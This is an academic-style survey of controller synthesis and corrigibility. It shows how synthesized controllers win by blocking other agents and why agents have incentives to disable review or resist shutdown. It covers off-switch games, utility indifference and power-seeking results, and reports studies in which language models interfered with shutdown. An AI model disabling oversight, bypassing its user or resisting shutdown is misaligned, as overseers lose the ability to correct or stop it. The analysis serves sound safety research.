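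## Checking whether the controller wins by blocking other agents

The controller cannot falsify an assumption that restricts only the environment's moves. But engineers often need broader assumptions, for example that another robot will keep doing its rounds, and the controller may be able to stop that robot. Specifications usually have the form "if the environment meets its assumptions, the controller meets its goals", so stopping the robot counts as winning.

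The problem appears in the nine-state example if the controller can also wait at state 3. Suppose an engineer assumes that the overseer eventually approves, and asks for a controller that reaches g under this assumption. Always submitting satisfies the specification. Waiting forever does too, because the overseer then never has anything to approve, which makes the assumption false and the specification trivially true. The engineer can rule this out by assuming instead that the overseer eventually approves if the controller keeps submitting. Waiting forever does not violate this assumption, so a controller that does so no longer meets the specification.

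*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) describes a flight system that adds small forces to a pilot's commands to reduce jitter. It can only do so if the pilot's commands are well behaved, so the specification assumes they are. But the pilot reacts to the forces, so the system could also satisfy the specification by provoking erratic commands, which would violate that assumption.

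### A robot that parks in the way

Synthesis tools do produce controllers that win by blocking other agents. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example in a maze with three columns and two rows. The controller is a robot that shares the maze with a moving obstacle, which is really another robot.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
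| Upper row | robot's goal | passage | obstacle's goal |
| Lower row | obstacle's goal and start | passage | robot's goal and start |

The robot and the obstacle must each visit both of their own goal cells infinitely often. In each round the obstacle moves first, then the robot sees the obstacle's new position and moves. Either can stay put or move one step to a free cell. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the only way between the rows is through the middle column.

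The robot cannot guarantee its goals against an arbitrary obstacle, which could sit in the passage forever. The engineer therefore assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting its own two cells, which requires it to keep clearing the passage.

Under this assumption, the robot and the obstacle can take turns. The robot waits in the lower right until the obstacle has gone up, then moves to the lower middle. Once the obstacle reaches the upper right, the robot goes up and across to the upper left. They return to the lower row in the same way, and both keep meeting their goals.

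The synthesis tool slugs found a different strategy. If the obstacle goes up, the robot moves to the lower left cell and stays there forever, so the obstacle cannot return to that goal. If the obstacle does not move at the start, the robot enters the passage and stays there, shutting the obstacle in its corner. In both cases the robot never visits the upper left cell. The strategy is still correct because the obstacle fails to meet the assumption.

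The goals in the maze require repeated visits. They are written in GR(1), a class of specifications whose assumptions and goals each consist of safety rules and sets of states to visit infinitely often. The loophole also exists when one arrival is enough, as the controller waiting at state 3 shows, but two details change. The controller can no longer block the environment once the environment has reached its goal. And a controller that has reached its own goal does not need to move again, so it may block others by stopping there. If the robot only had to reach the lower middle cell once, it could finish its task and leave the obstacle shut in the lower left.

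### Non-conflicting strategies

Majumdar and colleagues rule out blocking by requiring the controller's strategy to be *non-conflicting*, which means that every finite play that follows the strategy can continue under it in a way that meets the environment's goals. The environment need not take that continuation. This is the condition for machine closure, applied to the game graph once the controller's strategy is fixed, with the environment's goals as the liveness requirement.

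One play is not enough to tell whether a strategy is non-conflicting. In the maze, the turn-taking strategy first waits in the lower right. Another strategy also waits there at first, but takes the lower left corner as soon as the obstacle has gone up. If the obstacle never moves, both strategies produce the same play, in which neither the robot nor the obstacle moves. Only the turn-taking strategy is non-conflicting, however, because the two differ in what the robot would have done if the obstacle had moved.

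Engineers therefore cannot remove the fault by adding a condition on individual plays to the specification. They have to examine all the plays that a strategy allows together. If the environment's goal is to keep visiting a single set of states A, then A must remain reachable from every state that can occur under the strategy. In temporal logic, this condition is written AG EF A, where AG means "at every point of every play" and EF means "some continuation reaches".

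### The four-level fixed point

Majumdar and colleagues compute non-conflicting strategies with four nested set computations. Some sets start empty and grow, like the attractor, while others start with all the states and shrink, like the almost-sure region, until they stop changing. Logicians call the final set a *fixed point* and write μ for a growing set and ν for a shrinking one. The inner computations restart each time an outer set changes.

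The standard algorithm for GR(1) has three levels. With one set G for the controller to keep visiting and one set A for the environment, it computes

νZ. μY. νX. (G ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (not-A ∩ Pre(X)),

where Pre(S) contains the states from which the controller can force the next state to be in S. A state can enter the winning region in three ways:

- It is in G, and the controller can keep the play in the winning region Z.
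- The controller can force a step into Y, the states from which it is already known to make progress.
- It is outside A, and the controller can force the play to stay in X.

The last of these creates the loophole, because the play may then stay outside A forever.

The new algorithm adds a fourth set, W, which grows inside the other three. A state outside A is added to W only if some move from it, by either player, leads into W and the controller can force the next state to be either in W or in the part of X outside A. Since W grows outwards from states where the controller is making progress, every state in it has a path to G. The controller can no longer win from a state just because it can keep the play away from A.

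This changes the winning region as well as the strategy. In a ten-state game from the paper, the standard algorithm counts two states as winning even though no path leads from them to the controller's goal. The new algorithm excludes both.

A path to G may not lead to A, so the method then checks whether every play that keeps visiting G also keeps visiting A. If not, it adds A to the controller's goals. This doesn't change the meaning of the "if" statement, since "if A, then G" is equivalent to "if A, then both G and A". Majumdar and colleagues prove that the algorithm then finds a non-conflicting winning strategy whenever one exists.

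### Measured run times

In the worst case, both algorithms need a number of set operations proportional to the square of the number of states, multiplied by the number of goals on each side. Majumdar and colleagues added the new one to slugs and compared the two on larger mazes:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Goals per player | Standard algorithm | Size of strategy | New algorithm | Size of strategy |
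|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 2 | under 1 s | 10 states | under 1 s | 46 states |
| 3 × 10 | 10 | under 1 s | 34 | 8 s | 1,401 |
| 3 × 20 | 20 | 21 s | 64 | 201 s | 5,799 |
| 25 × 2 | 2 | under 1 s | 94 | 4 s | 2,144 |
| 63 × 2 | 2 | under 1 s | 397 | 32 s | 14,259 |

Every strategy from the standard algorithm blocked the obstacle. This is partly why its strategies are small, since blocking takes fewer instructions than taking turns. In a second set of mazes, the obstacle could move two steps at a time and jump over the robot, so the robot could not block it. On the 3 × 20 maze, the standard algorithm's strategy then grew from 64 states to 3,926, compared with 6,000 for the new algorithm. The standard algorithm took 37 seconds and the new one took 163. On the 63 × 2 maze, the standard algorithm was still much faster, taking 2 seconds compared with 54.

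All of these figures come from one family of mazes. On three other benchmarks, which had only safety requirements, the algorithms returned the same strategies in almost the same time.

A non-conflicting strategy may still block a real agent that is less flexible than the model. Majumdar and colleagues imagine an obstacle that must return to the lower left to recharge before going to the upper right. In the turn-taking strategy, the robot moves to the lower middle as soon as the obstacle goes up, so the obstacle cannot turn back. The strategy still counts as non-conflicting because the model contains a route to the upper right, even though this obstacle cannot take it.

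### The forklift that stopped for good

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, met the same fault in a physical robot. Their forklift had to keep delivering cargo between stations. An early version of the specification included two assumptions about its station sensor:

- While the forklift is stopped, the sensor reading does not change.
- If the forklift moves forward, it eventually leaves the station.

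The robot sometimes stopped permanently, even though both assumptions sound harmless. The controller drove it forward at a station and, if the forklift was still there one step later, never moved it again. The sensor reading could then no longer change, so the forklift never left the station. This violated the second assumption, so the controller no longer had to deliver anything.

To find the cause, Maoz and Ringert had their synthesis tool label each of the controller's transitions with a reason and the goal concerned. The reason was that the transition met one of the repeated goals, worked towards one, or prevented the environment from meeting one of its own. Using these labels, they traced the stop to the assumption about leaving the station, which they then rewrote.

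Other assumptions in the final specification show how to word such a condition safely. One is that a loaded forklift moving forward will eventually find a station unless it stops or goes backwards. Stopping does not violate this assumption, so the controller gains nothing by stopping.

The early controller had only 80 states, but the final ones had about 3,000, too many to inspect by hand. Maoz and Ringert wanted a tool that would find such cases automatically. They cite Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli, who call an environment *well-separated* if the system cannot force it to violate its assumptions, and suggest a way to test for this before synthesis.

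A robot can stall even when its controller isn't blocking other agents. In a later version, the sensor falsely reported a station, the forklift stopped to unload, and the next reading showed no station. The forklift then kept stopping forever. The faulty sensor had broken an assumption without the controller causing it.

### Levels of cooperation

Bloem and colleagues rank controllers by how far they let both sides succeed. They check whether each controller guarantees the assumptions or at least keeps them possible at every point, and do the same for the goals. Removing duplicates leaves 14 levels, six of which guarantee that the goals hold if the assumptions do.

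A computer supplier's contract illustrates the levels. If a customer's computer breaks, the supplier must eventually either deliver a new one or get the old one working and bring free printing supplies. The contract assumes that traffic jams on the way eventually clear, and that a technician with a clear road eventually fixes the computer. But the supplier itself can also block the road.

| What the controller ensures | What the supplier does |
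|---|---|
| only the "if" statement | blocks the road and does nothing else |
| the "if" statement, and its goals stay possible | blocks the road but keeps sending supplies, which is enough if the computer recovers by itself |
| the "if" statement, and the assumptions stay possible | sends a technician with supplies and leaves the road alone |
| its goals | keeps delivering new computers but blocks the road |
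| its goals, and the assumptions stay possible | keeps delivering new computers and leaves the road alone |
| its goals and the assumptions | impossible here, because the supplier cannot clear other people's traffic |

Non-conflicting strategies reach at least the third row. Neither that row nor the fourth is better in every respect, so engineers have to decide which row's advantages matter more. A supplier that sends a technician relies on the assumptions but doesn't violate them. One that delivers new computers behind a roadblock keeps its promise but blocks other drivers.

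The synthesis method builds a controller at the highest level it can guarantee, and the controller moves up a level during operation if the environment's behaviour allows it. For goals in temporal logic, the method takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as ordinary synthesis does, although Bloem and colleagues expect larger systems and longer run times in practice. The method does not forbid blocking, so it returns a controller from the first row if no better level is achievable. An engineer therefore has to check which level the controller reached.

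### Obliging games

Krishnendu Chatterjee, Florian Horn and Christof Löding introduced *obliging games* in 2010. The controller has a strong objective, which every play must satisfy, and a weak one, which must remain possible after every finite play. In *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (2024), Hausmann and Piterman call a strategy *graciously winning* if it achieves both.

Hausmann and Piterman use the whole "if" statement as the strong objective of an obliging game and the environment's goals as the weak one, which gives the same requirement as a non-conflicting winning strategy. Majumdar and colleagues consider obliging games harder to win than their own, because the controller has to meet its strong objective even if the environment breaks its assumptions. That is true when the strong objective is the controller's goal alone.

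One can solve an obliging game by turning it into an ordinary game on a larger graph. According to *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020), the number of states grows by a factor proportional to the size of an automaton that recognizes the weak objective. Hausmann and Piterman use a different construction, in which the controller proposes an entire future play that satisfies both objectives. The environment can follow this play or depart from it at any of its own states. If it departs, the controller must propose another play. If it departs infinitely often, the resulting play has to satisfy only the strong objective. They use this construction to prove that the memory a strategy needs grows only linearly with the size of the weak objective, whereas earlier bounds were exponential in general.

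The weakness of obliging games is that a gracious strategy may avoid some of the environment's requests on most plays, as long as the environment can always find some play on which it makes all its requests and the controller grants them. Non-conflicting strategies have the same weakness, and the obstacle that needs to recharge is an example of it.

### Assume-admissible synthesis

*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) replaces the "if" statement with a separate goal for each agent. It assumes that each agent uses a strategy that is admissible (undominated) for its own goal. The controller's strategy must also be admissible. It must reach the controller's goal against every admissible strategy of the other agents, so the controller cannot win merely by blocking another agent's goal.

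Their example is a scheduler that serves requests for two tasks. It must run task 1 within three rounds of a request and task 2 exactly three rounds after a request, and it must never run both at once. The environment must keep requesting both tasks, but it may not repeat a request before the scheduler has granted it. A scheduler that never runs either task therefore prevents the environment from meeting its requirement to keep requesting them.

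Under the "if" rule, one solution is a fixed script of requests and grants. After any departure from the script by the environment, the scheduler stops running tasks for good. This makes little sense if the scheduler is part of an operating system and the requests come from a device driver that was not written to follow the script. An assume-admissible scheduler runs task 1 first when both requests arrive together, then task 2 when it is due, and this works against every admissible environment.

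If every agent uses a strategy that meets the rule, they all reach their goals. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015) points out that the agents need not agree on particular strategies, only on the assumption that everyone plays admissibly. For goals that a play must visit infinitely often, deciding whether such strategies exist takes polynomial time.

The rule can still accept a controller that blocks other agents if an engineer applies it only to the controller. Schmuck and Majumdar note in *Dynamic Hierarchical Reactive Controller Synthesis* (2015) that every winning strategy passes under any assumption about the environment. At state 1 of the example, disabling review wins surely, so it passes even if the overseer's goal is to approve the work. Solving for the overseer too would reveal the conflict, because no overseer strategy achieves approval against a controller that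 disables review at once.

The rule also depends on the other agents pursuing the goals the model gives them. *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017) defends the rule by arguing that rational players use only admissible strategies. Schmuck and Majumdar apply it to a robot in an office building, where an employee could keep a door closed forever but is unlikely to. If the assumptions fail, their controller gets stuck, but it has not violated its specification up to that point.

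### A check for a finished controller

An engineer can test a controller for blocking without knowing how it was built. The test needs a model of the environment and a list of the environment's goals.

1. Combine the game graph with the controller's strategy. Keep all the environment's moves, but only those controller moves that the strategy makes. If the strategy uses memory, treat each combination of state and memory as a separate state. Find every state reachable from the start.
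2. For each environment goal, search backwards from the states that meet it, and flag every reachable state that the search misses. If the environment only has to meet a goal once, keep separate copies of each state for before and after, and never flag the "after" copies.
3. Repeat the search for each flagged state in the original graph. If the goal is reachable there, the controller's later moves are blocking it. If not, an earlier move put it out of reach, and the engineer should find out who made that move.
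4. List the environment moves that can occur from the start in the original graph but never occur in the combined system.

If step 2 flags nothing, the strategy is non-conflicting, so an environment that has to keep visiting several sets can visit them in turn forever. Each search takes linear time, so a controller with 3,000 states is easy to test even though it is too large to read. For the early forklift controller, step 2 would have flagged the states in which the robot had stopped permanently at a station.

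Step 4 finds restrictions that leave the goals possible. In the maze, the turn-taking strategy passes step 2, but the list from step 4 would include the move back down that the obstacle needs to recharge. Any strategy rules out some situations, so not every entry on the list is a fault, and an engineer has to judge which of the lost moves a real agent might need.

In the nine-state example, suppose the overseer's goal is to approve the work once. The check gives these results:

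| Start | Controller's strategy | Reachable states | Flagged states | Overseer moves that never occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disable review at once | 1, 5, g | 1, 5, g | approve and hold at 2 |
| 1 | submit once, then disable review | 1, 2, 5, g | 1 after a hold, 5, g after 5 | none |
| 1 | always submit | 1, 2, g | none | none |
| 3 | always submit | 3, 4, g | none | none |
| 7 | disable review at once | 7, 5, g | 7, 5, g | approve and stop at 6 |

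The second row shows why the list of lost moves is not enough on its own. The overseer can make both of its moves at state 2, but after one hold it can never approve.

If the overseer keeps holding, a sure-winning controller at state 1 must eventually disable review, which makes approval impossible. So no controller starting at state 1 can both guarantee reaching g and always leave the overseer able to approve.

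## When the other agent is an overseer who can hold or stop the system

The conflict at state 1 arises because the controller must guarantee reaching g even if the overseer holds forever, so it can submit only a limited number of times before disabling review. A random overseer removes the need to disable review at state 1 but not at state 7, because a hold only delays the system, whereas a stop is final. Only a helpful overseer removes that need at both states.

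The controller therefore has a reason to disable review at state 7 whether or not the overseer is hostile, because the goal gives it no credit for ending in d. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell's version of the point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Under the hostile model, the controller has the same incentive at state 1 too. An engineer who chooses that model as a precaution, to get a controller that works in the worst case, might end up with one that disables review in more situations.

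### When waiting for approval costs time

With a random overseer, a deadline or a preference for finishing sooner can give the controller a reason to disable review at state 1. Suppose the controller minimises the expected number of steps to g, and the overseer approves each submission at state 2 with probability p. The controller needs 1/p reviews on average, each taking two steps, so asking takes 2/p expected steps. Disabling review counts as 2 + c steps, where c is a penalty that the engineer adds. The controller therefore disables review if c is below 2/p − 2.

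| Approval probability p | Expected steps when asking | The controller disables review if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 198 |

Submitting a few times before disabling review never beats the better of the two plans, because the controller faces the same choice after each hold.

A fixed penalty for disabling review protects lenient overseers better than strict ones. With c = 10, the controller submits if p is above 1/6 and disables review if p is below 1/6, even though a strict overseer may have good reasons for holding.

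At state 7 the calculation also requires a value for success. Suppose reaching g is worth R steps and the overseer stops the controller with probability q. Both routes take two steps, so submitting loses qR on average, while disabling review carries a penalty of c. With R = 1,000 and q = 0.1, the controller disables review if c is less than 100.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue against relying on such penalties. They call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. In their view, a penalty for deception gives the system a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the designers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, which nobody would do. In the example, the cost c applies only to the two moves into state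 5, so it would not deter the controller from avoiding review in some other way.

### Deleting the moves that disable review

The engineer could instead remove the moves from 1 to 5 and from 7 to 5. This changes the regions as follows:

| Overseer | Region with the moves | Region without them |
|---|---|---|
| hostile | g, 1, 2, 5, 7 | g, 5 |
| random | g, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | g, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| helpful | all except d | all except d |

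State 5 stays in all three regions, but moves no longer lead to it, so it matters only if a play starts there. States 1 and 2 now behave like 3 and 4, where only the overseer can end the loop. State 7 is no longer in the almost-sure region because its only remaining move leads to 6, where the overseer might stop the controller.

If the engineer now asks for a controller that surely wins from state 1, a synthesis tool will report that none exists. The engineer has to accept that success depends on the overseer, and this dependence is arguably the reason to have an overseer.

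Deletion works only if the graph includes every way around review. If the controller could also split its work into pieces too small to need approval, and the engineer had not deleted that move, a sure-winning controller at state 1 would eventually have to use it. Deletion suits a machine with a short list of possible actions better than a system that can write and run its own programs.

### Counting a stop as success

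If d is made a second target, both of the overseer's moves at state 6 lead to a target. State 6 therefore joins the sure-winning region, and the controller at state 7 can submit and still be sure of winning. The region against a hostile overseer grows to seven states: g, d, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. States 3 and 4 stay outside because a hold still does not count as success. For the same reason, a sure-winning controller at state 1 must still disable review eventually.

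The change also rewards the controller for being stopped. In the earlier variant where the controller can give up at state 3 and go to d, giving up now wins surely. Against a hostile overseer, the controller must eventually give up. With a random overseer who approves one submission in a hundred, submitting until approval takes 200 steps on average, while giving up takes one.

Soares and colleagues analyse the same difficulty with numerical values. Their agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or do not, and the agent acts again. The programmers are a chance state whose probabilities depend on the agent's first action, so the agent can influence whether they press the button.

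For example, suppose completing the task is worth 10 and shutting down after a press is worth h. If the agent leaves the button alone, the programmers press it half the time. The agent can prevent a press, which lowers its payoff by 1, or it can ensure one.

| First action | Expected value |
|---|---|
| leave the button alone | 5 + h/2 |
| prevent a press | 9 |
| cause a press | h |

The agent prevents a press if h is below 8, causes one if h is above 10, and leaves the button alone in between. If preventing a press lowers its payoff by only 0.1, it leaves the button alone only when h is between 9.8 and 10. So the easier it is for the agent to interfere, the more precisely the designers have to set h.

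*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. This is meant as a tripwire, because an agent that found a way to escape human control would shut itself down instead of harming people. Soares and colleagues had objected that an agent without access to its own button might behave dangerously to make people press it, but Goldstein and Robinson reply that this problem is not so serious. In the example, the controller can reach d only through the overseer's decision at 6, so if d were its goal, it would have a reason to submit bad work.

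### Making the agent indifferent to a stop

Choosing one fixed value for shutdown is hard because the agent's prospects change as it works. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) considers an AI watched by someone with a finger on a detonator. The watcher may not deter the AI from misbehaving, since the AI could try to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the detonator is triggered.

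Soares and colleagues study a version of this idea that adjusts the value of shutdown automatically. Let N be the agent's utility from normal operation and S its utility from shutting down properly. After first action a, a press gives the agent S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

The expected utility is then E[N | no press, a] whether or not the programmers press the button. An agent that maximises it behaves before the press as though no press could happen. In the example, this resembles the earlier assumption that the overseer never moves from 6 to d. At state 7, submitting then looks as good as disabling review, and any positive cost c makes submitting better.

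Soares and colleagues find two faults in this solution. First, the agent has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. For example, if it writes software for construction machines, it will not give up any normal utility to make the machines obey a shutdown command.

The other fault is that the agent can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, its expected payoff is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so E[N | no press, a] rises to 10 and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different kind of conditional reasoning might fix this fault, but they consider the first one harder to fix.

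A more recent approach makes the agent neutral about how long it operates. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small gridworlds where pressing a button extends the game. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible however long the game lasted, and showed almost no preference between shorter and longer games.

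Thorstad objects that longer operation is often worth having. In one of his examples, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and only the longer game leaves time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a neutral one randomises between the two lengths, so it sometimes misses a coin. Adding more coins that can be collected only in the longer game makes this loss arbitrarily large.

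### Giving the overseer a goal of its own

The engineer could also require a non-conflicting strategy, which always leaves the overseer able to meet its own goals. This has no effect until the engineer states what those goals are, and different goals have very different consequences:

| Overseer's goal | From state 1 | From state 7 |
|---|---|---|
| approve the work | the controller must keep submitting | no strategy qualifies |
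| make at least one ruling | the controller may submit once and then disable review | the controller must submit |
| prevent completion without approval | the controller must keep submitting | the controller must submit |

If the overseer's goal is to approve the work, the requirement solves the problem at state 1, because the controller keeps submitting and reaches g whenever the overseer approves. At state 7 the requirement is too strong. Disabling review makes approval impossible, and submitting may do the same if the overseer responds by stopping the system.

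A goal of getting at least one ruling from the overseer is too weak at state 1, because the controller can meet it without obeying the overseer. A hold counts as a ruling, so the controller can ask once, receive a hold and override it.

Preventing completion without approval has the same effect as deleting the moves that disable review. It gives the overseer real authority, but the controller may never reach g from state 1 and may end in d from state 7.

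### Learning as if interruptions never happened

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong study agents that learn from rewards while people sometimes interrupt them. In their example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. If the robot learns to treat these interruptions as part of its task, it has more reason to stay indoors.

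Their solution models an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than as a move by the environment. The agent should then learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In the nine-state example, by contrast, all three overseers make moves in the game.

Whether an agent learns this way depends on the algorithm. *Q-learning* evaluates an action by assuming the agent will make the best available choice at the next step. Forced actions do not bias these estimates, so Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, provided the agent still explores enough. *Sarsa* uses the action the agent takes next, including a forced one, so it learns to avoid interruptions. In one two-state problem, the best route is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 with frequent interruptions, and Sarsa learns to take a route worth 1.8 on which no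 interruptions occur. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa learn from the action it would have taken without the interruption.

These proofs assume that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes a final state such as d. The method therefore suits temporary holds better than permanent stops. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent in any deterministic, computable environment, including those where mistakes are irreversible, but no computer could run that agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses the same problem for several agents learning at once.

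### Treating a stop as information

A stop may also be evidence that the system's plan was bad. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person's decision. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot tries to maximise the value to the person, but only the person knows U.

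State 7 resembles this game if disabling review means acting immediately and submitting means waiting. Suppose completing the task is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and, because it does harm, −20 with probability 0.2.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| switch itself off | 0 |
| act immediately | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| wait for a person who approves exactly when U is positive | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
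| wait for an overseer who approves 80% of the time, whatever U is | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |

Both overseers in the table approve equally often, but only the person's decision depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better than both if U might be either positive or negative. Waiting for an overseer who ignores U is never better than both, because its value lies between theirs, so a random overseer gives the controller no reason to submit at state 7.

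A reachability controller would have no such reason to wait for an overseer, even a well-informed one, since its goal leaves no doubt about whether reaching g is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person always decides correctly.

Because people make mistakes, waiting is better only if the robot's uncertainty is large enough to outweigh them. If the person in the table makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which beats acting immediately only if e is below 1/3. If the probability of harm is 1% instead of 20%, e has to be below about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

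They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow U. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random.

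Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot provides less value when it is too uncertain, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the robot estimates a person's preferences from what they communicate. A robot facing a fully rational person never disables its off switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

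### When the overseer and the system know different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

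| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. The assistant can raise the average to 7/4, the highest possible, by running version 1.0 code without asking and submitting only version 2.0 code for approval. It therefore bypasses the user on version 1.0, even though the user is perfectly rational and has the same goal.

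Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. Between these extremes, giving the user more information or letting the assistant send limited messages can make the assistant defer less. More information never makes the best possible outcome worse, but an engineer who wants to preserve oversight cannot assume that the assistant will defer more to a better-informed overseer.

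### Shutdown as a dead end with no overseer

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, leave out the overseer and treat shutdown as a final state in an MDP. They ask how many reward functions would lead an optimal agent to avoid that state. For example, suppose an agent can move to the shutdown state d or to any of three other final states, and each state has a different reward. Six of the 24 ways to assign the four rewards give d the highest one, so an optimal agent avoids d under the other 18.

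The same comparison gives a tie at state 7 of the nine-state example, where every play ends in either g or d. Swapping the rewards of these two states turns any reward function that favours g into one that favours d. The controller's incentive to avoid d there therefore comes entirely from its goal, not from the shape of the graph.

Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their long-run average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that optimal agents that give enough weight to the future tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that they offer no extended argument for this conjecture. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others.

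*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a similar model, with a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave. It argues that a system that does not resist shutdown could do only limited damage, because people would shut it down once they noticed a problem, but this assumes that they notice in time.

### Systems that do not play optimally

A synthesis tool solves the game exactly, so a controller it builds to win from state 7 will disable review. A system trained on examples or rewards may not do so. Turner and colleagues note that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise.

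Training algorithms also differ in how they respond to interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small environment in which an agent can step on a button to disable interruptions. The paper describes Q-learning as indifferent to interruptions. Sarsa is not safely interruptible without modification, and neither are *policy gradient* methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly.

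Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the theory to trained agents. They place an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and consider every reward function consistent with what it learned in training. In their model, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of these functions, where n is the number of alternative states whose rewards could be swapped with that of shutdown.

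Thorstad objects to the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one. Similarly, it might apply what it has learned about shutdown requests to a new situation. This is a strong objection to reading n/(n + 1) as a probability for real systems, but it does not show that an agent will learn the right lesson about shutdown from training.

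Thorstad makes a related objection to a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Thornley proves, under six assumptions, that an agent reliably prevents its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is not pressed. Thorstad replies that an explicit request to shut down changes the situation. The request may alert the agent to a disaster it had not foreseen, and an agent that cares about human preferences may dislike ignoring the request. He compares the agent to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

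Thorstad's agent has information or goals that the controller in the example, told only to reach g, lacks. The possibility that the system plays imperfectly is less reassuring, because the route from 7 through 5 to g takes only two moves and even a poor learner could find it. We need tests to find out whether a trained system would take such a route.

### Measurements of interference with shutdown

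Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, ran such tests on language models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, as the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported in May 2025. The models had to solve a series of basic maths problems and received a warning partway through that the computer would shut down. When researchers told them to allow the shutdown, all the Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied, but some OpenAI models interfered.

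*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) is a later, larger study. Another version, *Shutdown Resistance in LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%), even when explicitly instructed not to. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which sets a model's general instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

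Thorstad reports that three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction to the user's message reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

He gives four reasons for caution about these results. The task involved no significant harm, and the results come from one study of one task. Most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He also cites a re-test by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in which resistance disappeared in three leading models either when the instructions explained how to comply or when the team gave a reason for the shutdown.

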